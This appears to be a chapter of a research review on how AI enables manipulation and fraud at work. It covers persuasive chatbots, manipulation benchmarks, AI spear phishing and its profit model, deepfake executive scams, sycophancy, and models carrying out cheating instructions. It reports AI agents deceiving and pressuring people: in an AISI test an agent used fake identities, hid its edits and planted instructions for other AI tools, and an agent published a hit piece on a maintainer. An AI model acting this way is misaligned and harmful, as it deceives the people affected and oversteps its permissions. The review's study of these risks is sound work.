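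In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a Kindle book that they would actually receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five language models. The last column shows how well people spotted the promotion, measured as the average share of their guesses about promoted books that were right. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

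| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

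If people had chosen at random, about 20% of their choices would have been sponsored books, so moving those books up a list had little effect, while having the chatbot promote them had a large one. The chatbot was about a third less successful when it hid its sales pitch. The labels and warning reduced sponsored choices by less than six percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The choice of a free book matters little, and most participants probably had no strong reason to prefer one unfamiliar title to another. After they chose, the researchers offered them a dollar in exchange for the book, and people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as everyone else. Once they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points. Something similar might happen in an organisation when a purchasing officer asks an assistant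 to suggest three suppliers, all of them adequate. If the assistant's maker takes money from one of them, the officer may choose that supplier, remain satisfied and never learn of the payment.

More specific warnings seem to work better than labels. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them saw a warning with each manipulative reply, naming the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the aim than those of people who saw no warnings. In an early trial, the manipulation was so obvious that people often saw through it unaided, and the researchers had to make the model subtler. The researchers also knew the hidden aim because they had chosen it, whereas anyone writing warnings for a chatbot they hadn't built would have to guess at its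 aims.

Advice may change people's decisions much less when the adviser has no agenda. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 572 people decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery win between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody, and everyone knew which kind of adviser they had. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed how people divided the money. The AI that raised donations to Save the Children was instructed to raise money, which may explain part of the difference.

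### What simulated users can't show

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and ethics limits how harmful the manipulation can be. Many researchers therefore use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases for comparing models. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios covering topics such as shopping, life plans and emotional support. A language model generated most of the scenarios, which the researchers then screened by hand. Each scenario gave the tested model a hidden instruction about its goal. GPT-4o played the user for four turns, with a written personality and set of weaknesses.

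GPT-4o was also the judge, scoring each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, including false urgency, emotional blackmail and faked authority. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150, well ahead of the other nine models. These four are among the more capable models in the set, but GPT-5.4 is about as capable and scored lower, so it seems developers can make a model more capable without making it more manipulative. None of the 13,000 conversations contained a flat denial of facts. Faked authority was rare, but in conversations where it scored higher, the simulated user's resistance fell unusually steeply.

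That last result shows only that GPT-4o, playing a character with weaknesses written into its instructions, gave way when another model claimed authority. It doesn't confirm that Ruth should claim to speak for the legal department, because a person may be more or less suspicious than the simulated user, or may end the conversation. GPT-4o was also the judge, so any blind spot it has would affect both the simulated user's replies and the scores. The judge read the tested model's reasoning, which a real user normally wouldn't see. Fourteen trained human annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, which is a check on the judge but not on the simulated user.

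Akbulut and colleagues ran their policy conversations with simulated users as well as real ones. With simulated users, Gemini used cues in 64.5% of replies when told to manipulate and 22.3% when given only a covert goal, both more than double the rates with real people. The researchers think that simulated participants behave differently. They were also free to make Gemini act more aggressively because no human would read the replies, which may account for some of the gap. With both real and simulated users, Gemini used cues more often when told to manipulate than when given only a covert goal, so simulations may be useful for comparing models or instructions even where their rates don't carry over to an office.

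### Agents that manipulate without being told to

In these experiments, a researcher gave the system a goal that called for influencing someone. An agent might also manipulate a person who is an obstacle to a different goal.

In a 2025 test run by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, models threatened blackmail in a fictional company. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites such tests as evidence that leading models resort to blackmail in hypothetical settings. A system might likewise manipulate the staff who supervise it.

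In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could solve hacking challenges. The challenges took place on simulated networks, but AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

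In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a publicly used open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, often volunteers, who decide which changes to accept. It created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent's tactics were forms of the invented support and borrowed standing that Ruth might use on Helen.

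The agent had not been told to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so, and in some runs a faulty prompt led it to treat the challenge as unsolvable by permitted means. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but agents also broke them in some runs with correct instructions. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen. AISI also can't establish how far the agent was treating the people as part of a fictional exercise, though the maintainer was dealing with fake colleagues either way.

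An earlier event, in February 2026, happened outside a test. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in Python. Willison (2026) recounts that what was evidently an AI agent proposed a small speed improvement to the code, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to an article it had published accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. He had also set the task aside as practice for beginners.

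The article did not get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having. It did affect Shambaugh's reputation. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its article and not to his account or the original discussion. Separately, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations attributed to him that he had never written. It later admitted that AI had fabricated them.

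It is much less clear that this agent acted without being told to. It ran on OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, which gives each agent a file describing its personality. The default file includes instructions to "have opinions" and to be resourceful before asking for help, and the agent can rewrite it. Shambaugh thought it equally possible that the attack grew out of such a file or that a person had ordered it. The operator later came forward anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's follow-up post on Longterm Wiki, this person called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, but did not explain why it kept running for six days after the article appeared.

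Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether the agent acted unprompted, because one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people and be nearly impossible to trace. That is a fair warning to potential targets, but it doesn't settle whether agents act against people unprompted. The AISI case is better evidence on that question because its investigators had the agent's instructions and records of what it did.

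### When the target is another AI agent

As well as targeting humans, the Mythos 5 agent planted hidden instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read and carry them out. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

As people give more routine work to agents, some manipulation may happen between machines, with people learning only the result. Smith, Guo and colleagues tested this by giving two agents, each acting for its own user, up to 12 turns to agree on a meeting time. The first agent had instructions to negotiate fairly in the comparison runs, and to get its way by persuasion, by deception or by coercion in the others.

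Deception worked best, raising the average outcome for the first agent's user by about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Persuasion and coercion also secured some better slots, but more of those negotiations ended without a meeting, which cancelled most of the gain. An agent that pushes too hard can lose the deal, whereas a false statement about a diary is hard for the other side to check.

These agents were ordered to deceive, so the experiment measures what they can do, not what they would do unprompted. But Ruth could give her assistant such an order. If it arranges the meeting about Tom's project and falsely tells Helen's assistant that only late Friday is free, Helen will arrive tired, before anyone has argued about the decision, and she will have no reason to open the message containing the false statement.

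## How much cheaper and more personal does AI make deceiving staff?

Employees know what their colleagues worry about because they work together. A stranger who wants to deceive one of them has to find this out first. The time this takes used to protect most employees from anything more convincing than a crude lie sent to thousands of people at once.

### What a tailored deception requires

Phishing means sending a message that appears to come from someone trustworthy, so that the recipient opens a link, gives up a password or makes a payment. Spear phishing is phishing written for one recipient. Suppose a fraudster wants Priya, who pays her firm's invoices, to pay a false one. He has to research her job and the people who send her requests. He then needs a believable reason for contacting her and a message that sounds like the person he is impersonating. If Priya replies with a question,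 he has to keep the exchange going, possibly for days, without contradicting himself.

Tailoring a deception to one employee by hand is slow. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) points out that it also takes skill in deceiving people and some knowledge of the target's language and computer systems. AI reduces both the time and the skill needed. An AI agent can search the web for information about the employee and summarise it, and a language model can suggest a pretext and write the message in fluent Italian or Japanese. The model can also write the replies, and voice-cloning software can extend the deception to phone calls. The fraudster still has to receive the money in an account that nobody can trace to him, and a chatbot is little help with that.

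### When an attempt pays

A target is worth approaching when

p × G > c

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, G is what the fraudster gains if it does, and c is what the attempt costs him, including his time.

In a hypothetical case, an employee called Priya has a 5% chance of falling for a message that would gain a fraudster £200, so the attempt is worth £10 to him on average before costs. If the research and writing take £20 worth of his time, he loses £10 on average and leaves her alone. If software does the same work for 50p, he makes £9.50 on average, so the lower cost alone makes her a target.

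The same calculation gives the smallest prize worth pursuing, which is the cost of an attempt (c) divided by its chance of success (p). With a 5% chance of success, the fraudster needs a prize of more than £400 if each attempt costs £20, but only £10 if it costs £0.50. Falling costs therefore make it worthwhile to target junior staff and small organisations, which each offer too little to repay an afternoon's research.

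An AI system that writes less convincing emails than a skilled person could still be more profitable for an attacker, because each attempt costs less. If a successful deception brings in £200, an attacker who spends £20 per attempt has to succeed more than once in every ten attempts to make a profit. At 50p per attempt, he has to succeed more than once in every 400.

The model leaves out several things that work against the fraudster. Building the software costs money before the first email goes out. If many fraudsters do this at once, people become warier and p falls. If a person must handle the last stage of each success, he can pursue only as many victims as his staff can handle, and will go back to choosing the richest.

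### Trials of AI-written spear phishing

Researchers have measured p for the first stage of an attack by sending harmless phishing emails and counting who clicks the link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) did this with 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited participants around universities by offering a $5 gift card, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails.

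The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups. One group received an ordinary spam email, adapted until it passed the spam filters. Another received an invitation to join a research project, written by phishing experts to suit everyone in the group. For the third group, an automated tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email from it, using GPT-4o for the search and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the writing. The fourth group's emails came from the same tool, but a person could correct them first.

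The AI emails and the experts' email each had a click rate of 54%. Human corrections raised the AI emails' rate only to 56%, and the spam email's rate was 12%. The tool compiled an accurate and useful profile in 88% of cases and found the wrong person in 4%. The researchers did the same work by hand for four targets in about 34 minutes each, while the tool did it for about four cents.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the matching click rates for AI and the experts are imprecise. The experts also wrote one email for the whole group, while the AI wrote one for each person. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates as the earlier version, so its date doesn't mean it tested 2026 models.

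A much larger trial produced a less favourable result for AI. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) worked with the security office of TU Braunschweig, a German university, and emailed its 7,741 employees as part of the regular staff training on phishing. They started with only email addresses. A web search found public information for 4,010 of these, and 3,310 of those people received an email that AI had tailored to them. A senior researcher wrote individual emails to another 100, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received a generic email, written by either a person or an AI.

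| Email | Heiding and colleagues, 101 volunteers | Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | – | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI, checked by a person | 56% | – |
| Written by a human expert | 54% (one email for the group) | 24.2% (one email per person) |

Several differences between the trials could explain the gap. The Braunschweig staff receive regular training from the university and had been warned a week before the emails began, whereas Heiding's volunteers expected marketing. Czybik and colleagues ran small, freely available models on their own computer, as a secretive attacker might, and they regard the resulting click rate as a lower limit. Their trial was also a fairer test of what a human expert can achieve with individual attention, and the expert's click rate was more than twice the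 AI's. But the expert needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 emails, while the software took about 45 seconds per email and cost less than three cents for each.

Czybik and colleagues say that tailoring by AI almost triples the click rate, but this figure overstates the effect of tailoring. Only people with public profiles could receive a tailored email, while most of those who received generic ones had no public profile. In small comparison groups, people with profiles also clicked more on generic emails, at roughly 5% for the human-written version and 7% for the AI-written one. Compared with those rates, tailoring by AI raised clicks by a factor of about one and a half to two.

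The AI emails did not get more clicks when more public information was available about the recipient. The click rate was 12.7% for people with little public information, 12.1% for those with a moderate amount and 6.3% for those with the most. When given a long profile, the models tended to paraphrase it and drift away from the concrete details. People with a large public presence may also be more careful with email. They clicked slightly less on the generic messages too, although that difference could be due to chance. Larger models may also have coped better than the small ones used. In an informal test on a few consenting people, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models.

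The university had set its spam filter to let the trial's emails through. When the researchers tested the filter separately on 3,949 of their emails, it flagged one.

### From a click to money

A fraudster earns nothing from a click alone, so Heiding and colleagues' cost model also includes the chance that a click turns into money. They had no good figure for fraud and instead used one from legitimate marketing, where a median of 2.35% of clicks lead to a sale. They used an industry estimate of $136 for the average gain from a successful attack.

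On these assumptions, an email tailored by AI brings in an average of 53.8% × 2.35% × $136, or $1.72, and an expert's email brings in almost the same. The researchers count half an hour of the expert's time per email, worth about $17 at the average American wage. The AI email takes a minute of someone's time, worth 58 cents, plus five cents for running costs and internet addresses. The expert therefore loses about $31 an hour, while the AI user makes about $66.

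The result depends heavily on the borrowed figure for how many clicks lead to money. At 0.6%, the lowest rate the researchers consider, the AI user also loses money at American wages, though not at Russian ones. The model also overstates the expert's costs, because it assumes he writes a new email for each target, although in the experiment one email served the whole group. Heiding and colleagues expect all their profit estimates to be too high, because they leave out the work of turning a click into money.

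With the newer trial's 10% click rate, the same calculation gives revenue of about 32 cents an email. That covers the three cents it costs to produce one, but not a minute of human attention at the American wage. Mass deception of people like Priya is therefore profitable only if it needs almost no human supervision, and neither trial tested whether software can handle everything after the click.

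### Does tailoring to personality help?

The phishing tools used facts about people's work to tailor their messages. Some researchers have studied messages tailored instead to the recipient's personality, values or demographic group. An extrovert might read about a phone that livens up parties, while an anxious person might read about one that keeps her family safe.

Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages ChatGPT had matched to a psychological profile were more influential than unmatched ones. This held for both consumer products and political appeals, across four studies with 1,788 people. The GPT-4 debates run by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest that personalisation helps, since GPT-4's lead was statistically clear only when it had personal data about its opponents. But personalisation added less than half a point in the British experiments of 2025.

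The studies measured different things. Matz and colleagues relied mainly on people's ratings of short messages, comparing well-matched messages with mismatched or neutral ones. In a conversation of several turns, people reveal what matters to them anyway, so knowing their profiles beforehand gives the AI less of an advantage. We can learn little about Priya's case from either result, because a fraudster is trying to convince her that a request is genuine and part of her job, not to change her opinion.

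Facts about the target seem to matter more for deceiving staff than the target's personality. In Heiding's trial, about 40% of those in the AI groups who explained their reaction cited the personal content as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the spam group. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked 70 people to judge how suspicious emails seemed. On average, they found AI emails based on public social media posts slightly less suspicious than legitimate emails, and real spear-phishing emails clearly more suspicious. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the personal details from that of better writing.

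Neither study compared a message built on job facts with one built on personality, so the ranking is an inference. If it holds, a fraudster does not need a psychological profile of Priya when the firm's website names her manager and its main suppliers.

### Fake executives on the phone and on screen

The best-known frauds on companies use more than email. One in Hong Kong in early 2024 used several deepfakes, which are audio or video made with AI to imitate real people. SC Media's *Deepfake video conference convinces employee to send $25M to scammers* gives the police account. A finance employee received an email in the name of his company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. He suspected phishing, but his doubts went away when he joined a video conference and saw and heard deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He made 15 transfers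 to five accounts, worth about $25.6 million in all, and discovered the fraud when he contacted head office. CIOL's *AI Becomes A Weapon as Cyberattacks Jump 18% Globally In 2025* names the company as Arup, an engineering firm.

Everyone else on the call was fake. According to the police, the fraudsters built the images from publicly available footage, and the employee introduced himself but had no other direct exchange with the people on screen, who gave their instructions before the call ended abruptly. A prepared video would have been enough for this, which is less impressive than faking a live conversation. Lupa.cz's *Přesvědčit oběť, aby peníze poslala sama* (2026) says instead that the fake colleagues answered his questions, but the police are the more direct source. Lupa.cz adds that the police have apparently still not identified the culprits.

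The employee doubted an email and was reassured by seeing his colleagues, as a careful person might be. In terms of Helen's signals, a face on a screen used to be hard to fake, so relying on it was sensible. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, told the World Economic Forum that cloning a voice now takes 20 to 30 seconds of audio, and making a convincing video takes about 45 minutes with free software.

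In February 2026 a similar trick worked on someone much more senior, the then chairman of Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's largest banking group, Intesa Sanpaolo. He received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the group's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* reports that he then received a phone call in the AI-cloned voice of a senior lawyer. Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) reports that he believed the request and told his finance department to arrange transfers totalling €95 million. The authorities later recovered about €53 million.

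This account rests on two unnamed sources, and Digi24's *Escrocherie cu AI* notes that both Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. If the account is right, the fraudsters had to deceive only the chairman, whose genuine instruction then passed down the bank's hierarchy to the finance department.

American prosecutors describe the same method on a larger scale. On 5 November 2026 they announced charges against three men over frauds worth about $129 million. The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026) says the group targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting staff. An employee would get an email from the supposed chief executive about a confidential deal, then a call in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes his face. The "executive" referred the employee to another member of the group, who posed as a lawyer at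 a well-known firm and gave the payment instructions. No court has yet tested these allegations.

The fake lawyer matters because he seems to confirm the story independently. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026) says that one defendant kept a handwritten script for the part, with lines meant to stop victims from discussing the calls with colleagues. Some emails also asked the employee to sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to IBTimes UK's *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud* (2026). An accountant who believes she has signed a secrecy agreement is largely cut off from her colleagues.

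The alleged victims included two American hospital systems, a British financial technology company that lost $11.6 million, and a Florida pet food company that lost $5.2 million. The pet food company is not well known, which fits the prediction that cheaper attempts widen the range of targets. But the group still sought millions from each victim, and people played the lawyer and, allegedly, laundered the proceeds. In this case, AI took over one expensive part of an old fraud, imitating a known person, while people still did much of the rest.

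The method is also older than today's chatbots. In 2020 the manager of a Japanese company's Hong Kong branch sent $35 million after a call in the cloned voice of the parent company's director, according to SC Media, citing *Forbes*. The method often fails. An impostor imitated the southern Italian accent of Ferrari's chief executive, but could not answer a question that only the real one could have answered. In October 2024, according to IBTimes UK, an employee of a New York investment bank authorised a $2.8 million payment to the group charged in November. The bank's back office stopped the payment, although the employee had been deceived as thoroughly as the manager in Hong Kong.

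### Remote workers with false identities

Some deceivers seek a job instead of a payment. North Korean computer specialists have applied for remote work at foreign companies under false identities, and their wages go to a government under international sanctions. KnowBe4, an American company that trains other firms' staff to recognise deception, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired one. The man had passed four video interviews and a background check using a real American's stolen identity and a stock photograph altered with AI. KnowBe4 caught him when his work laptop began loading malicious software, and says he gained no access to its data.

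The hard part of posing as a genuine employee is keeping up the pretence for months. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep jobs at large American technology companies, and that some of them could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. That is a bigger change than cheaper emails, because a shortage of people with those skills had limited how many such jobs North Korea could fill. However, this is an AI company's account of its own users, drawn from records that outsiders cannot inspect.

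The scheme also needs people in the employer's country. AI can pass a coding test, but employers send laptops to a domestic address, and somebody there has to receive them and keep them running. An Arizona woman who did this from her home was sentenced in July 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. Her operation had helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million.

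### What the official loss figures show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 the year before, with losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. IC3 puts the losses from business email compromise, the category closest to the cases above, at $3 billion. In this type of fraud, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier, or takes over their email account, to divert a company's payment.

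The FBI's 2025 report was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives the total as 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses. Most of that money, about $632 million, was lost to false investments. The trade site PPC Land reports that AI-related business email compromise accounted for only $30.3 million, about 1% of all business email compromise losses.

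That 1% is a very poor measure of how much AI contributed, because IC3's analysts applied the AI label only when the complainant mentioned AI. Someone who has spoken to a deepfake of her chief executive may well mention it once she learns the truth, but someone who paid a false invoice because of a well-written email has no way of knowing whether AI wrote it. The trials suggest that such emails are the cheapest use of AI in fraud, and they are also the least likely to be labelled as involving AI.

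The label can also overstate AI's role. A victim may blame AI for a call made by a skilled human mimic, and a fraud that did involve AI might have succeeded without it. With only one year of AI figures, there is no trend to examine, and the rise in complaints overall could reflect more crime, more reporting or both.

A few large cases can also make up much of the total. The Florida pet food company and a Massachusetts mutual fund company allegedly lost a combined $9.8 million in 2025. If both complained to IC3 and mentioned AI, their losses make up almost a third of the $30.3 million. In a Gartner survey cited by Help Net Security, 41% of chief information security officers reported at least one incident in the past year involving a deepfake on an employee's audio call. This frequency doesn't necessarily contradict the loss figures, because an incident can be a failed attempt.

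Testing whether junior staff and small organisations are now worth targeting would require the number of attempts and losses by size of organisation, before and after the tools became cheap. Total losses can't show this, because a hundred small firms losing £2,000 each add very little compared with one fraud the size of Arup's.

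## How could AI change power struggles inside a workplace?

Colleagues don't have to research one another or forge an identity. Ruth already sits in Helen's meetings and knows what Tom's deputy complains about. But she may lack political skill, a complete record of Tom's mistakes, a helper who will do the dishonest parts, or control over what Helen reads. AI could help with each of these, though the strength of the evidence varies a great deal.

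### Manipulative colleagues without AI

In psychology, Machiavellianism is a personality trait that combines a cynical view of others with a readiness to deceive and exploit them. Everyone has it to some degree. Cody Harrell and Gary Burns, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describe two surveys of 360 employees of American companies. Employees high in the trait tended to manipulate colleagues' emotions, and this manipulation was associated with other harmful behaviour at work. Those who were also agreeable, or good at keeping their emotions in check, manipulated less.

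The researchers expected political skill, the ability to read social situations and build useful networks, to keep such people out of trouble. Instead they found that it could amplify the damage, because skilled manipulators chose their tactics better. If a chatbot can supply political skill to people who lack it, this result suggests that some clumsy schemers will become effective. But a survey can't show that giving people more skill would change how they behave, and a chatbot might equally encourage restraint, for example by advising Ruth not to send an angry email.

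Machiavellian bosses often escape any penalty. *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders* (Dolan, 2025) reports a meta-analysis of 163 samples with 510,925 participants. Followers of these leaders reported more abuse, more burnout and less job satisfaction, but the leaders were no less likely than anyone else to hold leadership positions or to seem effective to their own bosses and co-workers. Much of the data is people's opinions of one another, so followers who dislike a boss may rate him poorly on every question. Even so, a manipulative manager's bosses and co-workers seem to miss much of what his followers experience.

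### A private adviser

Ruth can describe Helen to a chatbot, ask how best to approach her, and rehearse the conversation with the chatbot playing Helen. Before chatbots, she could have done this only with a friend, who might have disapproved or told others.

A Delaware lawsuit has shown how an executive used an AI adviser. Krafton, a video game publisher, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million plus up to $250 million more depending on later results, according to Information Age's *CEO's devious ChatGPT scheme falls apart in court*. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) recounts that Krafton's chief executive came to fear that the extra payment would damage his reputation, and asked a chatbot how to avoid paying it. Krafton then set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate the payment down or take over the studio. On 1 July 2025 it dismissed the studio's three key employees,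 claiming that they meant to release the game *Subnautica 2* too early. It also locked the studio out of the online shop the studio used to publish its games.

The judge, Lori Will, wrote that Krafton's chief executive had used ChatGPT "to contrive a corporate 'takeover' strategy" (Fortune, 2026). She found that Krafton had followed most of the chatbot's recommendations, according to eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT's Recommendations Key in Defendant's Strategy to Take Over Plaintiff Company* (2026). These included locking down the publishing rights and, as Information Age describes, posting critical messages on the studio's own website. In March 2026 she ruled that the dismissals had breached the purchase agreement, reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the period for earning the extra payment.

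The plan's tactics, including an attack on reputation and a pretext for dismissal, are much older than chatbots, and a consultant might have suggested the same steps. The chatbot may have made it easier for the chief executive to carry on without agreement from the people around him. Zuckerman Spaeder's *How a Chatbot Broke Up a Corporate Marriage* notes that he ignored his colleagues' warnings. But executives also ignored warnings before ChatGPT existed, and one case can't show what he would have done without it.

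### Does flattery harden people's positions?

An AI adviser can also make a quarrel worse by agreeing with whoever is asking, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Computer says 'yes'* (Walsh, 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which one conversation with an approving AI left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict. If the same happens at work, Ruth might leave a chat about Tom surer of her case and less inclined to talk to him.

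The main evidence against this worry is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided after chatting with an ordinary AI, with an AI told to be more sycophantic, or with no AI at all.

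The ordinary AI flattered people, offering 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. The more sycophantic AI weakened this effect, but it did not push people significantly further apart than having no chat did. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for predictions, 82% expected the AI to drive people's choices apart. The AI probably brought people's choices closer together because it also raised facts and considerations they had overlooked. On tasks with a correct answer, it made their answers more accurate.

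The two results are easier to reconcile once it is clear what was compared. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that a 2025 paper, apparently an earlier version of the *Science* study, compared a flattering AI with one designed to do the opposite. The paper therefore shows that flattery matters, but not that people who consult a chatbot are less willing to make peace than people who consult nobody.

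The pessimists' case is also stronger for office quarrels than for the 30 decisions, because people in a quarrel may have reason to mislead the chatbot. Someone deciding how to invest has no such reason, but Ruth will probably leave Tom's recovery plan out of her account, and the chatbot can't raise a consideration it hasn't been given. Walsh makes a similar point about work, where much goes unsaid. Nobody seems to have tested this by following real colleagues through a dispute.

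People may also fail to notice the flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Participants who noticed a difference often attributed it to their own questions. One thought they had done worse with the more sycophantic chatbot because their questions were uninformed. No participant noticed that flattery had led them to rely on the chatbot too much.

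### Hidden advice

Colleagues often don't know when someone is using AI for advice. Axios' *Secret chatbot use causes workplace rifts* cites a survey by Ivanti, a security software company, in which 42% of office workers used tools like ChatGPT at work. A third of those, or about one in seven office workers, kept it secret. The figure is a rough guide at best, because Ivanti sells products to firms that worry about hidden AI use. Most of the secrecy probably has nothing to do with scheming. Some people fear that their employer will replace them, and others want an advantage over co-workers.

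They have some reason to hide it. Axios also reports Duke University research which found that people judge colleagues who use AI as less competent and less motivated. Ruth could therefore damage Tom's standing with Helen by telling her that a chatbot wrote his recovery plan, even if the plan is good.

### What monitoring data adds

Many employers record when staff log in, what they send and how fast they work. A manager who wants to get rid of someone can use these records selectively, because almost anyone's file contains a few missed deadlines and short-tempered messages. Finding them used to take days of reading, but a language model can list them in minutes, and every item may be true. Ruth did the same kind of filtering for her thirty-page briefing, but from a much smaller file.

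No known field study has measured whether managers do this more often once they have AI. The nearest evidence concerns how managers handle the monitoring of staff when a chatbot advises them. In an experiment described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making*, MBA students played managers in Amazon's delivery business. Their drivers were switching off an app that tracked braking, speed and phone use, because they found it invasive and sometimes unfair. One group of students consulted ChatGPT before proposing three solutions, and the other relied on its own experience.

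In a study where students proposed ways to manage an imaginary workforce of drivers, those who had consulted ChatGPT were about twice as likely to propose controlling measures, such as punishing drivers, adding cameras or encouraging them to report one another. The other group more often proposed listening to the drivers or reviewing their workload. The ChatGPT group favoured control even when ChatGPT had suggested gentler options. The researchers think that using the tool puts people into a detached, analytical frame of mind, but they didn't test that explanation separately. The article doesn't say how many students took part, so the doubling could be imprecise. The finding is a reason to worry about harsher management rather than manipulation.

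### Letting a machine do the lying

Ruth may not want to think of herself as a liar. If she asks an assistant to "make the strongest case for closing the project", it may leave out two satisfied customers without her telling it to.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments. Many of the experiments used a standard measure of cheating, in which people see ten rolls of a die, report the results and earn one cent for each point they report. Here the true rolls added up to 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes paid 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple computer program to report for them. The table shows how many people reported honestly or asked the program to.

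| How people reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote an exact rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Picked example data for the program to copy | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without spelling out how. The dial exaggerates this somewhat, because only one of its seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. Someone who moved it one notch from there counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers also compared the size of the false reports.

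Ruth, though, would give her instructions in ordinary language. When 390 people wrote such instructions, by their own account about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same as with exact rules. People didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. In a further experiment about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, the difference was significant but small. On average, people wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%.

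The larger difference was in how often people and models obeyed. People obeyed instructions to cheat fully only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) obeyed about 95% of such instructions in the die game and about 60% in the tax game. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did little to stop three of the four. The most effective measure was a ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. A firm would find that hard to copy, because it would have to foresee each kind of dishonesty and write a separate ban.

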